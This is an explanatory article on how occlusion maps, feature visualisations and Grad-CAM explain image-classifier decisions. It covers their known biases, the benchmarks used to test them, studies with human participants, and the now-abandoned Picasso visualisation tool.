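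Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16 patches of ImageNet photographs. As more patches went black, a ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph dotted with black squares looks a bit like. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The network changed its answers quickly even when the team covered the least relevant patches first.

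The bias can also push the network towards an ordinary answer, which makes it harder to notice. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), covering unimportant parts of a medical image skewed a tumour classifier towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. An occlusion map would wrongly mark those parts as evidence for the tumour. The paper's fix recalibrates the classifier's output probabilities, so it doesn't need access to the network's internals.

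No fill colour is neutral. Black, for example, hides nothing on a black background. Jain and colleagues used eight fill colours to make LIME maps, which hide random sets of regions. For the ResNet-50, the top regions agreed between colours hardly better than in random maps. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment with its own average colour hides less from the network than using one colour for all segments. The gap widens as the segments get smaller, because small segments are already nearly uniform.

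How much of a typical drop comes from the strangeness? Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, give numbers that allow a rough estimate. They continued the training of several networks on ImageNet with one random patch blanked out in half of the pictures, so that a missing patch became a normal sight. They then measured accuracy with the most damaging patch deleted:

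| Network | Accuracy on whole images, before → after | Accuracy with the worst patch deleted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% → 76.9% | 41.9% → 54.0% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% → 72.1% | 36.4% → 46.3% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 81.4% → 82.7% | 57.9% → 64.6% |

For the ResNet-50, the loss shrank from 34 points to 23, so perhaps a third of the original loss came from unfamiliarity with the hole and the rest from the missing content. These shares are uncertain because the extra training may also have taught the network to use backup cues it had ignored before.

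When a network is retrained to repair its occlusion map, the map then describes the retrained network, not the one in a car already on the road. Retraining a ResNet-50 took Hesse and colleagues about seven hours and barely changed its accuracy on whole images. Vision transformers offer a neater solution, since a tester can drop an image patch without replacing it. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer tested this way mostly kept its answer or moved to a related one. Convolutional networks can't be tested this way because their filters need a complete grid of pixels.

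Some convolutional networks tolerate grey squares. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two ResNet-50s with the same design but different training. The one with the more elaborate modern training still confidently picked the right class in heavily covered pictures, apparently because it had learned to ignore blank patches. Whether a fill-in is harmless therefore depends on the network, and you can't tell by looking at the picture.

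### Filling the hole with something plausible

If a grey square is too strange, a tester can put in pixels that might really have been there. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, call their version prediction difference analysis. It averages the prediction over many possible contents v of the covered region r:

p(c | x without r) = Σ_v p(v | surroundings) · p(c | x with r = v)

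The map then shows the weight of evidence, log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without r), where the odds are p/(1 − p). If the probability of a class falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1, so the weight of evidence is about 3.2 bits.

They slid a 10-pixel patch over the image. At each position, they drew ten replacements for the patch from a simple statistical model of how pixels vary together, given the two-pixel border around it. They compared this with pasting in patches from other photographs. Replacements drawn from the model gave maps that concentrated more on the object, while pasted patches gave too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

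The method took 20 to 70 minutes per map on the hardware of the time, depending on the network. A 224-pixel image has 46,225 patch positions, so taking ten samples at each position requires about 462,000 runs of the network.

A subtler problem is that a patch counts as relevant only if the network uses it *and* the surroundings don't reveal what it contains. For example, a good model will redraw the middle of a lane line from the ends that are still visible, so the output won't change and the map will show nothing there, even if the network steers by that line. Redundant cues also remain a problem, and Gu and Tresp aimed their zebra test at this method.

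Image generators have since made the replacements far more convincing, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the tester now needs a model of what images look like. *IBO* (2024) repaints covered areas of tissue slides with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into pictures step by step. Blücher and colleagues covered random regions of ImageNet photographs with five kinds of fill-in and measured how much probability the original class kept. It kept the most with diffusion fill-ins. Patches from random training photographs did badly, even though they came from real photographs, because they gave the network contradictory evidence.

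Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, object that a realistic fill-in may not remove anything. Their example is a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the occlusion covers the snow, the generator paints snow in its place, so the score doesn't change and the map wrongly shows the snow as irrelevant. If the dog is covered instead, the generator paints more snow, which may even raise the score.

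This seems right to me as far as backgrounds go, and it limits what generated fill-ins are good for.

Generated fill-ins suit tests of separate objects better than tests of backgrounds, because replacing a pedestrian with empty road removes the pedestrian completely.

### Insertion and deletion scores inherit the problem

Researchers often support a map with its deletion and insertion scores, which come from removing or restoring pixels in the map's order of importance. Suppose the picture given to the network that needs only one lane line is divided into left line, right line and background. If a map ranks the two lines first, the network's scores are 0.9 for the full picture, then 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 as the regions are removed, an average of 0.55. If a map ranks the background second, the scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, an average of 0.725. Lower is better for deletion, so the first map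 correctly gets the better score. However, the removed regions must be filled with something, and the choice of fill can change which method scores best.

Picard and colleagues show how the way a pixel is altered can change which pixels seem important, using a network that is just a weighted sum of pixels. Let pixel A have weight 1 and value 0.9, and pixel B weight 3 and value 0.1. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by weight times value, which is 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, so A matters more. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the score by half the weight, which is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so B matters more. Setting pixels to zero therefore favours occlusion and RISE, while adding noise favours gradient saliency maps, and neither result shows which map is better.

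They then compared 11 fill-ins on two real networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using more than 20,000 maps. A good fill-in should remove information, measured by how far the class scores fell, without pushing the image off-distribution, measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's late activations. No existing fill-in did well on both criteria, and the ones that removed more information also pushed images further off-distribution.

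On the ResNet-50, the deletion ranking of the methods changed with the fill-in. The insertion ranking looked much steadier, but this was because insertion starts from an image that is entirely fill-in, and on average 80% of the score came from strongly off-distribution images. Insertion therefore mostly favors whichever map makes the image look normal to the network fastest. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and most of its score comes from fairly normal images, so Picard and colleagues consider it the more promising of the two, given a good fill-in.

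Their own fill-in is an image optimised for one network until the activations entering the last layer are close to zero, which makes the image "empty" for that network. It gave a better compromise between the two criteria than the other fill-ins. The optimisation may not find the best such image, and every new network needs its own image.

Blücher and colleagues tried to make the benchmark independent of the fill-in instead. Using 100 ImageNet pictures, they ranked six attribution methods and a random map under 40 combinations of fill-in, region count and network. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important regions first and 23 when they removed the least important first. They point out that anyone could pick the combination that makes a favourite method win. They then subtracted the curve for one removal order from the curve for the other, which cancels the part of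 the drop that even a random map would cause. That left 7 rankings, which differed only among neighbouring and low-ranked methods. Picard and colleagues repeated this with 12 methods and 10 fill-ins, some of which destroyed more information, and found the combined score as unstable as the others.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show that changing the fill-in can change which explanation method ranks best. On handwritten digits, with noise as the fill-in, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output score backwards and divides it among the pixels, did worst of three methods, scoring 25.2 against 20.2 for gradient saliency (lower is better). With blur, LRP came first with 19.3, and saliency scored 23.0. Both fill-ins are common in published work. They suggest ranking methods over a range of settings rather than one.

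Ordinary tests count any change of label as a success, and random masks can cause one even when most of the picture is still visible. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) instead had the image generator Stable Diffusion repaint the most relevant 10% to 50% of the picture as the network's second choice of class, and counted a success only if the network switched to that class. The resulting rankings of explainability methods matched people's preferences better than those from older tests did. This agreement is evidence that highly ranked methods produce plausible maps, but people can prefer a map that is wrong about the network. The test also works only for classes that the generator can draw.

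### Patch size and other settings

The choice of fill-in seems to matter most. Blücher and colleagues varied one choice at a time and measured the share of the original prediction that remained after covering. That share varied by 0.188 with the fill-in, 0.074 with the number of regions, 0.055 with the network and 0.037 with the shape of the regions. The choices also interact. Simple fill-ins such as grey worked better with a few large regions, while generated ones worked better with many small regions, since a small hole is easier to fill realistically.

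Patch size is also a serious problem for maps that use a plain sliding patch. Bansal and colleagues compared maps made with 29-pixel patches to maps of the same images made with patches from 5 to 53 pixels. Changing the patch size altered these maps more than changing the settings of the other methods they tested altered theirs. They also found that training networks to resist tiny pixel changes made gradient maps much steadier but did little for occlusion maps, perhaps because hiding a whole patch is not a tiny change. The main finding of *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) is that, for methods that cover segments, segmentation and smoothing matter more than the choice of method.

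Some results hold up when the occlusion settings change. After training the networks with missing patches, Hesse and colleagues got similar rankings of attribution methods with 16 and with 64 patches per image. A tester who can't retrain the network can at least repeat the map with two or three very different fill-ins, such as grey, blur and a generated background, and distrust any region that appears with only one of them.

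### Why occlusion is still worth doing

Despite these faults, D(r) is a real change in the network's output, which is not true of many other maps. Bansal and colleagues recall earlier experiments in which some attribution methods behaved like edge detectors and gave similar maps even after researchers had randomised the network's weights. They also found that Guided Backpropagation, which cleans up a gradient map by discarding negative signals during the backward pass, made two networks look more alike than they were. The similarity between the gradient maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 and a quite different, specially trained network rose from 0.239 to 0.377 when the ResNet-50's map was cleaned this way.

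Large patches also have an advantage over scattered pixels, because removing a few well-chosen pixels can fool a network without removing anything a person would call evidence. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports such adversarial effects for integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty image to the real one, but not for occlusion or LRP.

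In the benchmark by Blücher and colleagues, where a random map scores 0, Shapley values scored 0.47, removing each region once scored 0.33, and plain gradient saliency scored 0.25. LRP scored 0.35, about as well as single removal, and needed only one backward pass. The benchmark works by covering regions, so it may give higher scores to methods that do the same. But Shapley values still scored 0.40 when computed with a different fill-in from the benchmark's.

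A tester who compares attribution maps without removing anything from the input can miss differences in what networks rely on. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examined two networks that estimate from ultrasound video how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Their attribution maps overlapped an expert's outline of the left ventricle to a similar degree, at 3.55 and 4.20 times the level of random maps. But removing the ventricle from the video showed that one network's estimate depended on it six times as much as on a control region of the same size, and the other's only twice as much. In 62% of cases, the second network's estimate didn't change at all when either the ventricle or the region its map had picked out was removed.

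The easiest of these fixes is to occlude a control region as well, using the same size and fill-in as for the region under test. Any effect the occlusion has regardless of what it covers should appear in both results, so the difference between the two drops in output is better evidence than either drop alone.

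## What can feature maps show, and what can they not?

Feature maps can show which patterns the filters inside the network respond to, information that occlusion does not give directly. Researchers have several ways of turning feature maps into pictures, the simplest of which is to plot their values as an image. More elaborate methods give clearer pictures, but more of what appears in them comes from the method rather than the network.

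### Drawing the maps and finding what excites them

A program draws the raw maps by running the network on one image, storing a layer's activations and showing each map as a small grey picture, with brighter cells for stronger responses. The eight-layer classifier of Zeiler and Fergus has 96 maps of 55 by 55 cells after its first layer, enough to make out the edges in a photograph. After the last convolutional layer and its pooling, it has 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells, and neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart in the image. Drawing programs often stretch each map to fill the full range from black to white, so a map with a peak of 0.1 looks as strong as one with a peak of 50.

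A raw map shows where a filter responded, but not what it responded to. If a cell is bright over a dog's head, the filter may be responding to ears, fur, a round outline or the contrast between the head and the sky. To narrow this down, a program can run thousands of images through the network and keep the few that activate the map most strongly. It then crops each image to the receptive field of its strongest activation, and the viewer looks for what the crops have in common.

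Sometimes the common element isn't obvious. For one layer 5 map, Zeiler and Fergus found nine patches that seemed to have little in common, and they needed a further technique to show that the map responded to the grass behind the objects. Whole images can be even less helpful. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in the early layers of vision transformers often respond to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the paper shows those patches alone.

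### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

The technique that revealed the grass was a deconvolution network, which runs the layers of a trained network in reverse. The program picks one activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and repeats three steps for each layer until it reaches the pixels:

1. Unpooling. During the forward pass, the program records where the largest value was in each pooled block. If pooling reduced a block of 1, 5, 2 and 3 to 5, unpooling puts the value back in the second position and fills the other three with 0.
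2. Rectifying. The program applies ReLU again.
3. Filtering. The program multiplies each value by the filter's own numbers and adds the results at the positions the filter had covered.

With the two-by-two edge filter from the first section, an activation of 2 becomes a small patch with −2 in the left column and 2 in the right. The patch is dark on the left and bright on the right, like the edge that caused the activation. In a deep network, the recorded pooling positions come from one photograph, so the result looks like a faint piece of that photograph with only some structures remaining.

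Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations of many feature maps this way. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to text and to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 maps were more specific to particular classes, responding to dog faces and birds' legs, for example. Layer 5 maps responded to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

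Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to fix faults in the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its first-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse detail and to little in between. Its second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when a grid samples fine detail too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4. They reduced the stride to 2 and the filter width from 11 pixels to 7, and both faults largely disappeared from the pictures.

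The top-5 error (the share of images whose correct label is not among the five most probable) fell from 18.1% in their copy of the original network to 16.5%, and the top-1 error fell from 40.5% to 38.4%. The pictures prompted the change, but only the error rates could show that it helped. Halving the stride also gives the first layer about four times as many positions, and the extra detail might have lowered the error even if no one had noticed the aliasing.

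### Generating an image that excites a filter

Instead of searching through photographs, a program can make its own image. Activation maximisation usually starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the chosen activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step as

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) the activation and η the step size. For the edge filter, with pixel values limited to between 0 and 1, the process ends with a black left column and a white right column, where the activation reaches its maximum of 2. A deep network has many local peaks, so different starting images can lead to different pictures.

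Without further constraints, the result is often fine-grained noise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares it to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes designed to fool a network. The usual remedy is to rotate, rescale and crop the image at random after each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. *SALVE* (2025) also penalises large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. These constraints make the image readable, but they also determine part of what it shows, and a viewer can't tell which part from the image alone.

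The image with the highest activation is not always the clearest. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualization to a network that predicts brain responses. It generated several images for a brain region known to respond to faces, and the cleanest face did not have the highest activation. Small numerical differences also made runs with identical random seeds diverge, although the images still looked like faces. The paper recommends comparing several runs by eye instead of picking the one with the highest score.

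### Weighting the maps by their effect on the output

None of these techniques takes into account what the rest of the network does with a feature map. Grad-CAM, which stands for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, includes an estimate of this. It starts from the feature maps A¹, A² and so on of the last convolutional layer, and from the class score yᶜ before softmax. The weight of map k is the average, over its Z cells, of the derivative of the score with respect to each activation:

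α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏ_ij

The heat map is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ α_k Aᵏ)

Here is a worked example for the class "cat", with two maps of two by two cells:

```
                 map 1 (cat's ear)    map 2 (dog's face)
activations      4     0              0     3
                 2     0              0     1

derivatives      1.2   0.6           -0.4  -0.2
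                 0     0.2            0    -0.2
average          0.5                 -0.2

weighted sum     2    -0.6
                 1    -0.2

heat map         2     0
                 1     0
```

ReLU sets the right-hand column to zero because the dog's face counts against "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues apply it because they want only the regions that support the class, and without it the maps located objects less accurately. For a steering value, ReLU would discard everything that pushes the wheel the other way, so a tester should leave it out and keep the negative values.

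In the example, the bottom left cell has an activation of 2 but a derivative of 0, so a small change there would not alter the cat score. The heat map still gives it half the peak value because Grad-CAM applies one average weight to the whole map. This problem doesn't arise in networks that average each final map and pass the results straight to a weighted sum, since every cell in a map then has the same derivative. For those networks, Grad-CAM gives the same map as an older method, CAM, apart from a constant factor.

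Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, far fewer than an occlusion map takes. In *Grad-CAM*'s example photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM and occlusion maps look very similar. *Grad-CAM* also reports a test in which a box was drawn around the brightest area for the network's top label. The label or the box was wrong for 56.5% of ImageNet validation images, against 61.1% with a gradient saliency map. However, the heat map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks used, before it is enlarged to the size of the image.

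Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on Grad-CAM by computing attributions in the middle layers of a ResNet-50. With the best layer chosen for each measure, these attributions scored 0.706 for insertion and 0.044 for deletion, against 0.684 and 0.147 for Grad-CAM. The fill-in problems from the previous section apply to both measures.

Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) designed *Region-CAM* to cover whole objects, because ordinary class activation maps (CAM) highlight only the most distinctive parts. Their maps overlapped the true outlines by 60.1% on average, compared with 46.5% for CAM. Such maps are useful for finding objects without hand-drawn outlines. But if a network recognises a dog by its face alone, a map of the whole dog shows less accurately what the network used.

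### Scrambling the weights

If a map explains a trained network, it should change when the network's learning is destroyed. To test this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, first replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

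| Method | Effect of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the two previous methods multiplied together) | Almost no change |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Still looked similar, but the signs of the values were scrambled |

The table makes Grad-CAM's result look clearer than it was. On one measure of similarity, its maps scored about as high as those of Guided Backpropagation, perhaps because they are smooth blobs, which tend to resemble each other.

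Guided Backpropagation's maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to multiplying by the input. Where a handwritten digit's background is 0, the product is also 0, so the digit remains visible even if the gradient is pure noise. They also cite a 2018 analysis by Weili Nie's team, which found that Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution networks both partly reconstruct the input.

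By that analysis, the sharp outlines in Zeiler and Fergus's layer-by-layer projections may come partly from the photographs and are weak evidence about the filters. The choice of the nine patches is better evidence because it depends on the trained weights. Their occlusion test, in which a map's activity fell when the grey square covered the pattern in its projection, is also better evidence.

Several replies dispute how much the randomisation checks establish. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of random noise does very well on the similarity measure, because two unrelated noise maps never look alike. The check therefore favours noisy methods such as plain gradients. They also note that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake,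 no upper layer can use it, so a good map should leave the lake dark both before and after the scrambling. In a ResNet, connections that skip over layers carry information past the scrambled ones. When the team scrambled single layers of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained correlated with the original scores.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the task can distort the comparison because it influences both the trained weights and the test images. For example, if every image shows one object on an empty background, almost any method will highlight the object.

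Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when they covered the regions that each map ranked highest. This is compatible with Adebayo's result. In most ImageNet photographs the network uses the main object, so a method that outlines the object will usually pick regions that matter, even if it depends little on the weights. The method would fail when the network has learned to use something else, which is unusual but is the case a tester most wants to find. Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the weights. If a map stays the same when all the weights are random, a tester can't use it to find a fault in them, but a map that changes may still be noise.

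### Do the pictures help people predict a response?

If a generated image explains a feature map, someone who has studied the image should be able to predict which new photographs will excite the map. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using Inception V1, a 2014 network also trained on ImageNet. Participants studied reference images for one map and then chose which of two photographs excited it strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were right 82% of the time with images generated by a popular method published by Chris Olah and colleagues in 2017, and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that excited the map. They also answered several seconds faster with the photographs.

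Experts did no better than lay participants. Photographs helped participants more than generated images did, even for maps that the researchers had picked because their generated images looked clear. One of the two test photographs had a very high activation and the other a very low one, so predictions for ordinary photographs would probably be worse.

Generated images might still be better than photographs for finding what causes a response, because in photographs a dog's eye nearly always comes with a dog's face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with occlusion in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of photographs that excited a unit (here, the average of one feature map) and covered part of each copy with a 90-pixel square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the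 other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more.

They were right 68% of the time after seeing generated images, 66% to 67% after seeing photographs or other alternatives, and 60% after seeing no reference images. Most of their above-chance accuracy therefore came from the test photographs alone, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter. Generated images added about eight points, and ordinary photographs nearly as much.

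### Pictures that show something unrelated

A generated image can also misrepresent how a unit behaves. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by building a circuit of six units into Inception V1. One unit is a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during activation maximisation. The circuit passes on the response of a feather unit if the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut unit if it is artificial. The final unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its generated image shows a doughnut.

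They could make the picture show any pattern, including the Mona Lisa. Doing this to the entire last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Their other method added filters that are inactive for natural images and respond only to the extreme activations that generated images reach. It gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same picture without changing accuracy. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) altered a ResNet-50 so that the picture for its "wolf spider" output looked more like a Dalmatian, while the network kept an accuracy of 75.1%.

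These attacks require access to the network, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that such tampering may rarely be plausible. So they also tested an ordinary Inception V1, generating an image for each class and comparing its activations, layer by layer, with those from photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a generated cat image resembled those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. An image that activates the "cat" output through different intermediate activations is poor evidence of how the network recognises real cats.

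Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the highest and lowest points of a function reveal very little about the values in between. For example, two units that respond to brightness might both give 0 for a black image and 1 for a white one. One rises to nearly 1 as soon as the image is slightly grey, and the other stays near 0 until the image is almost white. Their maximising and minimising images are identical, but their responses to most photographs are opposite. The proof limits what such images can guarantee, but it doesn't show that most of them mislead. The layer-by-layer test is better evidence about real networks. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to form ideas, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

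Newer methods try to keep generated images closer to real ones. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stopped maximising the activation. Their program adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have the same spread of values as those from real reference images. They generated pictures for ImageNet classes with four methods and checked whether a ResNet-50, the network the pictures were supposed to explain, recognised the class. They then repeated the check with CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text:

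| Method | Recognised by the ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Olah's 2017 method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO (2023), which copies the typical frequency content of photographs | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, which matches averages from the training data | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |

CLIP recognised 69.1% of real photographs, so VITAL came close. VITAL's pictures also got far more high ratings than those of the other methods in a study with 58 people. Participants rated how well a picture matched a word or a set of reference images, which is easier than predicting a response as in the earlier studies. VITAL also builds its pictures to resemble real images of the class or real patches that excite the unit, so some of the match comes from the method itself. For the same reason, it would probably do well on the layer-by-layer comparison, but a good result there would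 be weaker evidence than for other methods.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticise both generated images and collections of top examples. Generated images can be unlike anything natural, while a collection that includes every image above some threshold tends to fill up with images that barely pass it, so moving the threshold slightly can change what the feature seems to mean. They propose drawing images from

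q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is how likely the image is in nature, s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. This makes strongly activating images more common without cutting off the rest. In a two-dimensional toy problem, where both approaches had the same average activation of 7, the distance from the natural distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 for this formula and 0.62 for a threshold.

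For real images they use a diffusion model to supply p(x), and they tested the method on DINOv3, a recent vision network. However, the diffusion model is an image generator, so it also contributes to the picture. Görgün and colleagues object to generators because a viewer can't tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

### A filter can respond to something the output ignores

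Even a perfect picture of what excites a filter doesn't show whether the network's output depends on that filter. Suppose a network averages each of its last feature maps and computes its "cat" score as a weighted sum of those averages. Map A has an average of 10 and a weight of 0, so it adds nothing to the score. Map B has an average of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it adds 3. Someone who picked the brighter map would choose A, although only B affects the score. Similarly, the strongest map for the car photograph responded to the lettering, but the classifier depended on the wheel.

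Görgün and colleagues found the same thing between layers of a real network. They studied a unit in a ResNet-50 that detects animal ears. On a photograph that excited this unit, one of the earlier maps feeding into it responded strongly to the ears and another responded strongly to the background. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the ear unit's response among these earlier activations, and the background received almost no share. Pictures of the two maps would have shown a strong, well-located response in each, but not that only the first contributed much to detecting the ear.

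Grad-CAM weights feature maps to address this problem, but it computes the weights from derivatives, which can badly mispredict the effects of large changes. VisualBackProp, a method for steering networks, combines feature maps without using gradients and doesn't estimate their effect on the output. The direct test is to switch off one feature map, for example by setting all its activations to zero or to their usual average, and run the remaining layers again. This is occlusion inside the network, and it has the same weaknesses as occluding the image. Zeros may differ as much from the later layers' usual inputs as a grey square does from the first layer's, and another map may carry the same information.

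## What was Picasso, and can such a tool reveal a wrongly learned cue?

In 2017, Merantix, an AI company in Berlin, released Picasso, a program that draws occlusion maps and saliency maps. It was more general than earlier programs, which often worked with only one programming framework or even one network. Henderson and Rothe (2017) built it because a network can score well on tests while relying on a shortcut. They hoped that maps would expose such mistakes, and several research teams have since tested whether maps can.

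### How Picasso worked

Picasso was a small web server written in Python with Flask, a toolkit for web applications. Users installed it with one command, ran it on their own computers and opened its page in a browser, where they uploaded images, chose a visualisation and adjusted its settings. Picasso could produce occlusion maps, gradient saliency maps or a list of class probabilities. Its occlusion maps, like Zeiler and Fergus's, plotted the probability that remained when part of the image was covered, so the important regions were dark.

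It worked with networks built in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, or in Keras, a simpler interface to it. The download included a trained VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, and networks that read handwritten digits. To connect a different network, the user entered the framework and the location of the saved weights in a configuration file and wrote three short functions. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Picasso*, a walkthrough by the developers, explains them:

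- *preprocess* turned an uploaded picture into the form that the network expected.
- *decode_prob* attached class names to the output probabilities.
- *postprocess* reshaped values from inside the network back into an image, which saliency maps needed.

Adding a visualisation required one Python file and an HTML template to display the result. If the file declared any settings, Picasso built a settings page for them. Its automated tests checked that each new visualisation rendered without errors, but a visualisation could pass and still misrepresent the network.

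Merantix used Picasso to try to understand why networks failed to mark out the road or detect objects in driving images, why some advertisements got more clicks than others, and which regions of a CT scan or X-ray contained irregularities. Henderson and Rothe mention these uses in one sentence and report no results from them. Picasso was built for networks that take an image and return class probabilities. A network that labels every pixel as road or not road returns probabilities for each pixel, so a developer would first have to decide which number to track and adapt the code.

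### Is it still maintained?

Picasso's development was short. PyPI's *Picasso* (2017), the package's download page, lists the first release on 16 May 2017 and the latest, version 0.2.0, on 7 June 2017. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, dates the last code change to March 2018 and counts 19 open issues. The developers had intended Picasso to become a project of the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software. The foundation held a creation review in July 2017 but lists no releases, and in July 2026 its metrics page showed no activity for the project. Nobody has formally closed Picasso, but it is abandoned in practice.

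Captum is the closest maintained counterpart to Picasso for PyTorch. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* describes version 0.9.0, which includes occlusion, gradient saliency, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Shapley values. Captum used to have a viewer, Captum Insights, which displayed attributions in a ready-made widget. According to PyTorch's tutorial, the viewer needed Flask, as Picasso did. Captum's developers retired Captum Insights after version 0.8.0.

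Xplique is a TensorFlow toolbox that also works with some PyTorch models. It offers attribution methods and feature visualisation, and piwheels' *Xplique* lists a release in February 2026. PyPI's *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2* warns that some of its methods may fail with Keras 3 and recommends TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier. MONAI has occlusion functions for medical images, and MathWorks' software has them for MATLAB users. All of these tools require the user to write code, so none is a direct successor to Picasso's upload page.

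### A feature-map viewer for driving networks

ARRK Engineering, a German company that makes tools for validating AI, built a viewer for the networks that recognise other road users. *Convolutional Neural Networks* (Butcher, 2021), a trade magazine article, reports the company's description of it. The viewer draws the feature maps of every layer while the network processes video or a webcam picture. ARRK says it maintained about five frames a second while drawing 90% of the possible maps, roughly 10,000 pictures. An engineer can strengthen, weaken or switch off individual neurons and immediately see how the detection changes.

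The company's accompanying method, Neurons' Criticality Analysis, scores each neuron by its effect on correct recognition, and the engineer sets the threshold above which a neuron counts as critical. Some neurons make recognition worse. The engineer can also add noise, remove colour filters or mask part of the picture.

Switching neurons off and measuring the result is better evidence of reliance than looking at feature maps, for the reasons in the previous section. But a neuron's high score means only that correct recognition depends on it. If a network recognised lorries by a company logo, the analysis would rate the neuron that detects the logo as important to keep. The article gives no example of a wrongly learned cue that the tool found.

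### The tank story

Henderson and Rothe open their paper with a story from a 2008 book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. The US Army wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It classified the other 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

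Henderson and Rothe say that the story may be apocryphal, and it very probably is. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects versions going back to the early 1990s and finds no original source for any of them. The versions also contradict each other. In the 1992 account by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. In others, the cue was the angle of the shadows or a difference in how the film was developed. The photographs come from satellites in one version and from a firing range in another.

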